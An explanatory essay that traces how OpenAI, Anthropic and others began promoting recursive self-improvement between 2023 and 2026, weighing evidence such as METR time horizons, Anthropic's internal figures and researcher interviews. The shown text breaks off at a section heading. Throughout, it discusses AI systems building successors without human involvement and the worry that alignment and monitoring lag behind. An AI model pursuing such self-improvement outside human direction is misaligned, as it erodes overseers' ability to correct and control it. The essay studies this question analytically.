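# Why Frontier AI Developers Began to Advertise Recursive Self-Improvement

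## What the companies said, and when they began to say it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same, without needing human involvement. The idea dates from the 1960s, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have only recently begun to talk publicly about working towards it. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discussed AI that does AI research mainly as a way to keep later systems safe. In September 2026 its chief scientist wrote that the company was directing its research towards RSI. Two months later Anthropic, the maker of Claude, told prospective shareholders that approaching RSI could add to its competitive advantage.

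### What the terms mean

People disagree about whether RSI has "started" partly because they use the term for different things. The most familiar is ordinary use of AI tools, in which a researcher chooses the goal and the method, asks a model for code, checks it and carries on. Automated AI research goes further, with the AI doing the work of a researcher or engineer, whether or not a person directs it. OpenAI distinguishes two grades of automated research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an "automated research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its "automated AI researcher" would, according to Fortune (2026), set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

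RSI requires more than that. An AI system has to produce a better successor on its own ("fully autonomously", as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it), and the successor has to be better at producing the next one. Turing Post's practical test of the second condition is whether the gains from AI assistance make the next round of research more effective. A coding assistant that saves every engineer two hours a day becomes part of a recursive process only if the engineers, or the assistant, use those hours to build an assistant that saves more time.

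Automated research is a step towards RSI, but a company could take that step and go no further, as some researchers would prefer. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recommends building AI that does research together with people, in the expectation that this would be easier to follow and steer than direct self-improvement and would find the missing breakthroughs faster.

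The companies have not kept to one definition of RSI. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI published a policy document, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). In a passage reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI reported "early signs" of RSI in current systems and defined it as AI development "itself accelerated by AI". By that definition, any laboratory whose programmers get real use out of a coding assistant has begun RSI. Three months later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used the strict sense in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), writing that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today". He wrote that AI agents were already speeding up parts of research, but that this was only "evidence of the direction of travel". The two statements are compatible only because they define RSI differently.

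Journalists have stretched the term "recursive self-improvement" further. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applied it to models that keep learning after their makers have finished training them, though continued learning does not in itself involve building a successor. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told Axios that his company was exploring this kind of continued learning.

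### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". History of Information's *Irving John Good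 Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes this well-known passage without the final condition, which appears in the fuller version on Bookmate.

Getting from "could design better machines" to "explosion" requires an assumption about the returns to each redesign. If the first redesign improves the machine by 50%, the next by 25%, the next by 12.5%, and so on, the machine never becomes two and a half times as capable as it was at the start. If every redesign adds 50%, ten rounds make it about 58 times as capable. The passage doesn't specify which pattern to expect, and present-day sceptics raise the same problem. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of the company Mechanize, who pointed in June 2026 to "data and compute bottlenecks".

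### The public record, 2023 to 2026

- 5 July 2023. OpenAI announced, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a team whose goal was "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", alignment being the work of making AI systems follow human intent. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, explained on a podcast, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that OpenAI would then ask this system to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.
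- Late 2023 to April 2025. OpenAI first issued its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks, in late 2023. The version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of dangerous capability, and The Decoder lists AI self-improvement among them, beside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity.
- 10 June 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the use of AI to make better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, granted that this was not the same as a system updating its own code autonomously.
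- 30 July 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, began a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, by reporting "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow "but undeniable" and gave no example of it.
- 28 October 2025. On a livestream, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave dates: a research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
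- December 2025. OpenAI opened a blog for its alignment researchers. Its first post, *Hello World*, describes their subject as how to develop and deploy AI safely, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI)".
- February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that, by the company's account, had helped to engineer itself. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes the claim.
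- May 2026. OpenAI advertised for a researcher to study future risks from systems capable of RSI, at up to $445,000, according to OECD's *OpenAI Offers High-Paying Role to Address Future AI Self-Improvement Risks* (2026).
- 3 and 4 June 2026. OpenAI's blueprint came out, and a day later Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which put RSI in the future but possibly nearer than most institutions were ready for.
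- 6 September 2026. OpenAI published two texts on the same day. One reported that the company had met its intern target. In the other, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that he expected the current speed of progress could carry on into RSI.
- 9 September 2026. Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules for frontier developers and for shared measures of progress towards RSI.
- 10 November 2026. Anthropic began its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors that precedes a first sale of shares. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read weblog, transcribed part of the accompanying video. In the section with cofounder Tom Brown, the company explains "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a given amount of computing power go further: with a fourfold multiplier, 25 units do the training work of 100. As RSI approaches, the pitch continues, Claude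 will find such multipliers by itself and their number will grow faster and faster.

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of these statements, and of the two, only OpenAI gave calendar dates for its targets. Conclusions about these two companies may not apply to Meta or Google DeepMind.

The abbreviation "RSI" is newer than the idea. OpenAI's alignment researchers used it in December 2025 but still spelled it out. In January 2026 Richard Socher, the head of the search company You.com, was promoting a start-up devoted to AI that improves AI, and Axios cited a Bloomberg report that it might be worth about $4 billion. *RSI Is the New AGI* says the phrase then "erupted on social media" in June and credits Anthropic's post. Sakana AI, a Japanese research company, launched an RSI Lab. By 6 September, Willison was joking that it was "RSI day at OpenAI" and noting that one of the company's two pieces did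 not expand the acronym. He thought RSI was becoming OpenAI's new name for its goal, which it had long called AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds).

### The livestream of 28 October 2025

In the October livestream, OpenAI turned a general ambition into two deadlines. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, quotes Pachocki defining the later target as "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects." Harvey reports that OpenAI planned to reach it by improving algorithms and letting models think for far longer, perhaps with whole data centres working on a single problem. Models at the time could handle tasks with a thinking window of about five hours. Pachocki added that superintelligence might be less than a decade away.

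Reporters presented OpenAI's dates as firmer than Altman had. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying of the intern, "we think it is plausible". The Information called it a "very specific prediction", and The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* presented the same dates as a plan. OpenAI itself later referred to the intern as a "goal". OpenAI's description of the 2028 system also changed. Pachocki had used the word "autonomously", but in September 2026 OpenAI wrote of an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". The date remained March 2028, so anyone checking whether OpenAI met the target will first have to decide which system it promised.

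The setting is relevant to OpenAI's motive. The company completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation that same day, and Harvey points out that the for-profit side could now raise the enormous sums its plans required. Along with the targets, Altman disclosed commitments of about $1.4 trillion for some 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, and said that OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to sustain its plans. But the broadcast was an hour of questions from the public that also covered erotica on ChatGPT and the retirement of popular older models, which is a slightly unusual format for an investor pitch.

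The Information also wrote that an automated AI researcher had been "the holy grail for companies like OpenAI for quite a while", and was one reason why OpenAI had put so much effort into coding. If that is right, OpenAI already had this ambition before October 2025, when it publicly set a date for achieving it.

### Goals, forecasts and warnings

Some of these statements are goals, some are forecasts and some are warnings, and the difference affects how anyone could check them. A company can miss a goal without having misled anyone. A forecast with a date turns out right or wrong. Warnings are harder to check, because the people who give them may act to prevent what they warn of.

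OpenAI's March 2028 researcher is a goal, at least in the company's later wording. Zuckerberg made a forecast when he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". OpenAI's decision to track self-improvement as a dangerous capability amounts to a warning. So does a joint statement that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reproduced on his website. In it, cofounders and chief scientists from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories also made a forecast, giving as their reason that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

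Pachocki's essay combines a forecast, a goal and a warning. He has "a strong expectation" that progress could continue into RSI. He writes that "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI" because he believes that is the only way to remain at the frontier. But he is also concerned that no one is prepared, and he warns that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. He acknowledges the tension, writing that greatly accelerating the research is where the current path leads, but not necessarily the right collective action. The essay can therefore be cited as evidence of both competitive motives and sincere alarm.

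OpenAI was already combining promises with warnings in July 2023, when it presented its goal of building an automated alignment researcher, forecast that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and warned that it could lead to human extinction. I. J. Good had done much the same in 1965. He called for the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine and predicted that it would start an "intelligence explosion", but added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Companies still combine the two, but between 2023 and 2026 their goal widened from automating alignment research to automating AI research in general, they set deadlines for it, and their audience came to include people deciding whether to buy shares.

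### Four explanations and three questions

Companies may advertise recursive self-improvement (RSI) for several reasons. Their leaders may sincerely think RSI could be close and want others to know. The companies may also be competing for capital and talent, since investors and researchers are likely to favour whichever company looks closest to achieving RSI. A company might be seeking government favour by describing the danger early and offering to help write the rules. The claims may also be hype, meaning that they are stronger than the evidence supports, whether or not the speaker believes them.

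Supporters of these explanations often confuse three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the speakers believe it, and why they say it in public. Evidence on one settles little about the others. Executives can be sincere and mistaken, as founders of failed companies often are. They can also be right about RSI and still have chosen the week of the announcement with a fundraising round in mind. Measurements of what AI systems do for research help show whether the claim is true. Private records, and choices that disadvantaged the company, help show whether the speakers believe it. Judging motive requires looking at audience and timing, because people don't publicize everything they believe. For example, even if OpenAI had cherished its "holy grail" for years, that belief alone would not explain why it announced the dates in October 2025.

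Clark answered the third question for Anthropic when he told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that the company had always found it best to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what is coming. He also said it wanted lawmakers to hear about RSI early. His answer is equally consistent with sincere belief and with a bid for influence in Washington. Fortune (2026) also observed that the company, then worth almost $1 trillion on paper, was preparing to sell shares.

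More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Hype is a claim that goes beyond its evidence, and people can make such claims out of sincere belief or to gain money or influence. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June post. The mix of motives may also differ between people at the same company, such as Lehane, who deals with governments, and Pachocki, who runs research. It is useful to ask whether a speaker would have made a particular statement without one of these motives, for example whether Altman and Pachocki would still have named a month for the automated researcher if OpenAI had not faced $1.4 trillion of commitments in October 2025.

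## The case that the companies believe it

On this explanation, Altman and Pachocki would have talked about an automated researcher with or without $1.4 trillion of commitments, because they expect to build one. Insiders who describe their own reasons give similar accounts, saying that they saw the technology work before the public did, that it kept working, and that they came to feel it was irresponsible to stay quiet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave roughly that account to Big Technology in 2025. He said that as more powerful systems drew nearer, he had wanted to say so "more forcefully, more publicly". Pachocki dates his own conviction to mid-2023, when an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that made him confident about scaling up reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He writes that he and a colleague spent that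 night at the office, wondering how to alert people to what was coming.

Pachocki published that recollection three years after the event, so it is weak evidence of what he thought at the time. The technical reasoning is easier to assess because most of its steps are public.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which mostly teaches it to imitate what people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model then practises on problems with known answers, such as competition maths questions. It writes out many attempts at each problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely. Because people don't have to mark the attempts, a developer with more computing power can give the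 model more practice, as long as there are problems that the model solves some of the time.

OpenAI introduced the public to the method with o1 in 2024. In its introduction to a podcast with the model's makers, Sequoia Capital says o1 backtracks and corrects itself when it has more time to think, which developers had struggled to get earlier language models to do. Self-correction matters in long tasks because an early error can otherwise affect every later step.

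Pachocki explained the choice of maths in an early 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. It is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a maths problem than whether it has written good software, and maths problems can be as hard as anyone likes and still have a right answer. He also saw a "definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research, and said many of OpenAI's best researchers had trained as mathematicians.

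The same method looks promising for AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments. Many of these experiments produce a number, such as the speed of the training code or the new model's score, so developers can train and test models on research tasks in much the way they do on maths. Partly for this reason, Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, expects AI to improve faster at AI research than at other work. He adds that the engineers who build these systems are better judges of research than of poetry. He also argues that there is a feedback effect, because a model that becomes better at AI research, unlike one that becomes better at contract law, is useful for making the next model.

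### Agents that can run the experiment

Models that could only reason would still have needed a person involved in every experiment. Someone has to edit research code, run it, check the results and edit it again, and early chatbots could do only the first step. Anthropic describes its staff in 2023 copying short snippets from a chat window into their editors. Coding agents took over these steps from 2025 onwards, first by writing and editing whole files and then by running the code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

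The companies had partly planned this. According to Big Technology, Anthropic concentrated on code because programmers would adopt a good tool quickly and because the tool could help Anthropic develop its own models faster. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in 2025 that the tool was speeding up that development. Asked about an intelligence explosion, he said he thought it could be "two or three years away" but could also take much longer.

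By early 2026 OpenAI was using its coding agent, Codex, for most of its programming, and Pachocki told his interviewer that he took this as a clear signal that the September target for a research intern was on track. He said the quality of the current model had begun to determine the pace of the research, and that internal models had come up with some minor but useful ideas. But he did not expect any system that year to make sense of an instruction as open as "Go solve alignment". In September OpenAI reported that its agents were doing about three days of work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*), though this figure does not measure how much of that work was worth doing.

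### How long a task a model can finish

For evidence from outside the companies, believers usually cite METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is how long a human expert would need, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert 12 hours.

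METR times people on each task and runs each model on it about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. It attributed the gains to greater reliability, recovery from mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools, which fits the believers' account of what reinforcement learning and agents had added. METR (2026) revised its tasks, re-estimated 14 models and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the longest horizon came from an early version of Claude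 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026.

| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success | Figure given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 3.5 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | about 1.5 hours | Anthropic |
| o3 | 2025 | about 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
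| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | The Decoder |

All these figures come from METR's tests, though from more than one version of them, and METR's revised estimate for Sonnet 3.7 is only an hour. Still, nearly all the growth came after March 2024, in the period when reasoning models and coding agents arrived.

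People inside the companies understandably extrapolate from these points. Using a doubling time of roughly four months, Anthropic suggests that in 2027 AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks. That conclusion holds even at the older, slower rate of one doubling every seven months. Starting from 12 hours in early 2026, three doublings give 96 hours, a little over two working weeks. This takes a year at the four-month rate and 21 months at the seven-month rate, which is still late 2027.

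The conclusion does depend on the growth continuing, and there are reasons to expect some slowing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can't keep increasing a budget item tenfold a year once that item is a large part of the total.

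The measure is also least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most to the believers' case. METR's suite has 228 tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of them take a person 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that measurements in this range were too unreliable to extrapolate from. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) adds that all the tasks behind the main estimate involve software engineering or research. That limitation matters less for predicting the automation of AI research than it would for nursing. But someone at METR chose each task and decided what would count as success, which researchers have to do for themselves.

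### Anthropic's figures from the inside

Public tests can't measure how much AI speeds up the work of the company that built it. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark tried to measure this with data from inside Anthropic. Their best-known finding is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If anything, this understates the share of hand-written code that Claude has replaced, since the rest includes files that other software generated.

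The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

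Two of the tests come closer to research. In one, which Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Comparing models on the same code is more informative, and it shows a very large improvement. Reinforcement learning ought to produce this kind of improvement, since results can be scored with a clock and a set of checks.

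The other test measures judgement. Anthropic's staff went through real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher investigated an open-ended problem with Claude, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments at which the researcher took a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

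Testing a model on moments selected because the human got them wrong gives it an obvious advantage, as Anthropic acknowledges. In a footnote, Anthropic reports a check on 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong, in which the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the test doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and the result in the footnote is evidence against that. The test may show that Claude is getting better, but the judge was also Claude, and with 129 cases each figure has a sampling error of around eight or nine percentage points in either direction.

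The essay's closest example of automated research is a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

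Favaro and Clark also acknowledge general limits. They write that RSI is "not inevitable" and that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals. They discuss a future in which the curves flatten, though they think this unlikely. They also bring up Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If coding and running experiments take 80% of a project's time, and AI does them ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI does them instantly, the project goes only five times faster. Anthropic had already run into this limit when human code review became a bottleneck. Its figures on code and tasks therefore can't establish how much faster AI itself was improving. METR's assessment of Anthropic and the company's later R&D Automation Index address that question more directly.

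The caveats matter more than the headline numbers in judging whether the companies are sincere, because a company that wanted only to impress could have left out the 20% figure.

### Pachocki's argument from scaling

Anthropic bases its argument on measurements, while Pachocki bases his on a view of what has driven AI progress. He writes that around 2017, OpenAI found that more computing power consistently improved results in several projects, and it reorganised its research around a few methods that could make use of much more of it. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, and observes that the people who make them tend to have access to the most computing power.

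Automated research then looks like the next stage of the same process. In ordinary scaling, more computing power produces a more capable model, while the number of good researchers stays roughly fixed. Once models can do research, more computing power also increases research effort, which Pachocki calls "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". A company that declined to automate research would be like one that declined to scale in 2017. Pachocki therefore thinks OpenAI has to steer its research towards RSI to stay at the frontier.

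He also answers people who list the things AI still can't do. He argues that a system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things. If research depends mainly on abilities that scale well, weaknesses elsewhere won't slow it down.

Readers can't check the evidence for the last step, because Pachocki bases his forecast of RSI on "internal results" that the essay doesn't give. He also says that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Anyone who believes all three should be a bit less sure about where the next few years of training will lead.

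He writes that OpenAI thinks it could make its models better at mathematics research with additional focus, but does not prioritise this because of the urgency it feels about RSI and automated alignment research. This remark is better evidence of his beliefs than the forecast is. If the remark is accurate, the company is giving up an advance it could show off now for one it expects later.

### What researchers said when their names were off it

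*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closer to researchers' private opinions than published essays do, since essays are written with an audience in mind. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025, shortly before OpenAI announced its dates on the October livestream, and published the answers without names. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier developers, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

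Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which coding tools gradually become more autonomous and then start to do research. According to Field, 12 of the 21 who gave a clear view thought existing trends would be enough for AI to match human AI researchers. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. One laboratory scientist considered METR's trend when making plans. If the trend holds, this person said, "you can put it on a calendar", and a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would have reached that horizon in the spring of 2027. About six months after the interviews, Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

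Worrying about a risk is different from expecting it soon, and 16 of the same interview transcripts include scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Twenty people ranked the risk among the most serious, so at least 11 of them must have expressed both the worry and the doubt. Eleven interviewees mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned data.

Opinions divided roughly by employer. Staff at the frontier developers mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one laboratory scientist thought the process would be much more gradual than people imagined. All the laboratory staff reported regular internal discussions of recursive improvement, and some said that their leaders started them,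 whereas a doctoral student said that raising the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The study's percentages are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the topic. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field identified the themes without a second reader to check him, and used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories.

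The study is better evidence of sincerity than that. Anonymous scientists could not use an academic interview to attract investors or impress senators, and they were saying privately much of what their employers would soon say publicly. The interviews can't show what chief executives think, although participants told Field that discussions of RSI regularly reached Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Later, by Field's count, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies put their names to the joint statement on how close automated AI research might be, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

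### From checkable tasks to research questions

This reasoning can be sincere and still be flawed, and its weakest step is generalising from tasks with checkable answers to research as a whole. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees, including both believers and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, which they called creativity or taste and often expected to be harder for AI. Two of them said the difficulty was more specifically validation, because a model can produce any number of ideas and the hard part is telling which ones are good.

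Reinforcement learning has no obvious way to teach a model to choose research directions, because it needs answers to check against and nobody knows in advance which directions will pay off. A doctoral student in the study pointed out that the value of research ideas has a long tail, with many mediocre ideas and a few that matter enormously. Models tend to learn what is typical of their data, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise an exceptional idea beforehand. If that's right, a model could become superhuman at every benchmark in this section and still need a person to tell it what to work on.

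Favaro and Clark reply that great ideas aren't usually what moves the field. Breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude already does this work well. Even if it never acquires taste, they argue, each researcher can steer far more work than before, and the acceleration still compounds. This is a good argument for faster progress, but not for RSI by Anthropic's own definition, because a process that needs people to choose its direction isn't fully autonomous. By Amdahl's law, the pace would also depend more and more on those people as the rest of the work sped up.

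They also suggest that taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. They base this on the test on researchers' wrong turns, which is weak evidence as it stands.

Pachocki replied, in the interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, that tasks with vague goals and tasks that take a very long time are difficult in much the same way. For example, someone given a precisely stated maths problem that will take a year knows what counts as success but not what to do on the first day, and has to judge partial progress without an answer to check it against. A model that learns to work for a year on checkable problems would therefore have to learn something like research judgement. Pachocki reported "very encouraging signs" from training in less checkable fields but gave no figures. His argument is plausible, and one could test it by checking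 whether models get better at choosing questions as they learn to work on longer tasks. However, a year-long problem gives the training procedure only one result after a year of work, so the method provides little feedback on the long tasks his argument depends on.

### Believers choose these companies

The other problem is that the insiders' confidence may be weak evidence, because it may partly reflect who chooses to join the companies. Some interviewees in Field's study said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the frontier companies, which offer enormous salaries and research budgets, as well as a chance to influence the technology. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers expect RSI soon. If half of those 100 join a frontier company and only 5% of the other 900 do, the companies end up with 50 believers and 45 others. Most of these recruits would expect RSI soon, even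 though nobody had changed their mind or seen any new evidence.

Anthropic's founders fit the pattern. Amodei joined Baidu, the Chinese search company, in 2014, and while working on speech recognition there he was struck by how smoothly performance improved with scale. He later led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, then left in December 2020 with like-minded colleagues, including Clark. Clark told Big Technology that the strangest thing was "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". He was describing Anthropic when it had fewer than two dozen people.

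This kind of selection makes it more likely that the leaders are sincere, because people who bet their careers on rapid progress in 2020 did not invent the belief for a share sale in 2026. But it also means that their agreement adds little to the case for RSI, since they came to be in their positions partly because they held this belief. Working among people who agree, and who all hold shares, can strengthen the belief further, so they could be deceiving themselves even if nobody is lying.

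The believers answer that they have been closer to the evidence. A former laboratory scientist told Field and colleagues that people inside remember the objections from two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". The growth in METR's time horizons, an outside measurement, gives this some support because it has broadly matched the believers' predictions. But those predictions were about what models can do, while RSI is a claim about what happens when models improve their successors without people, which neither side has yet had the chance to observe.

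Not all leaders of frontier companies share Amodei's confidence. In 2025, Hassabis and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both suggested that the industry needed further breakthroughs to reach human-level AI. That summer, LeCun's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the public that superintelligence was in sight.

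## The case that they were competing for capital and talent

Zuckerberg had a practical reason to sound more confident than LeCun in the summer of 2025, because he was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. Meta was making very large pay offers to researchers at rival companies, and people are unlikely to change jobs to pursue a goal that their new boss calls distant. The other frontier developers also need researchers with rare skills and far more money than private companies normally raise, and both tend to go to whichever company looks likely to win. The prospect of RSI gives investors and recruits a reason to choose early, since it implies that a company slightly ahead today could soon be far ahead.

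### How a small lead could grow

A carmaker a year ahead of its rival will probably still be about a year ahead next year, because a better car doesn't help anyone design the next one. AI may be different, because a better model might help design its successor. Suppose one AI company is a step ahead of another, where a step is the progress a company makes in a year at today's pace. The leader has just built a model that could double the speed of its research, while the follower is still working at the old speed. The gap two years later depends on how fast each company works in the meantime.

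| Research speed | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same at both companies | 3 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
| Doubles at the leader now and at the follower a year later | 5 steps | 3 steps | 2 steps |
| Doubles at the leader only | 5 steps | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Doubles every year at both, with the follower a year behind | 7 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |

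An investor who expects the scenario in the last row should back the leader now and accept years of losses, because the cost of catching up keeps growing.

The same numbers also show a weakness in the argument. In the second and fourth rows, the follower has reached three steps after two years, which is where the leader stood after one. The follower is still only a year behind, even though the gap in capability has grown, so the leader can still be caught. To prevent that, the leader would have to turn its better model into something the follower can't get a year later, for example by earning so much from customers that it can buy up the available chips.

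The follower may be able to buy the leader's model instead of waiting a year. If the leader sells the model to everyone immediately, both companies double their speed at the same time. After two years the leader has five steps and the follower four, and the follower is six months behind instead of twelve.

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to limit this kind of help by releasing Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that made it less useful for building frontier language models. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could accelerate their own development. Willison reports that the company backed down after an outcry from researchers. He also quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, who objected that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research. Anthropic may have had safety in mind, but it would have had little reason to restrict this help if it expected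 the model to provide no research advantage.

Estimates of the possible speed-up are guesses. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, gave a talk on the subject at Anthropic in September 2023. He guessed that software, meaning everything except additional computing power, had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He said that AI that could fully automate AI research might make software progress ten times faster. If the other half of progress continued at its old rate, overall progress would be 5.5 times faster. Davidson added that bottlenecks such as diminishing returns might prevent this. Diminishing returns would also favour the follower, because the leader has to find new ideas, which become harder to find, while the follower can copy the ones that worked.

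### The 2023 fundraising document

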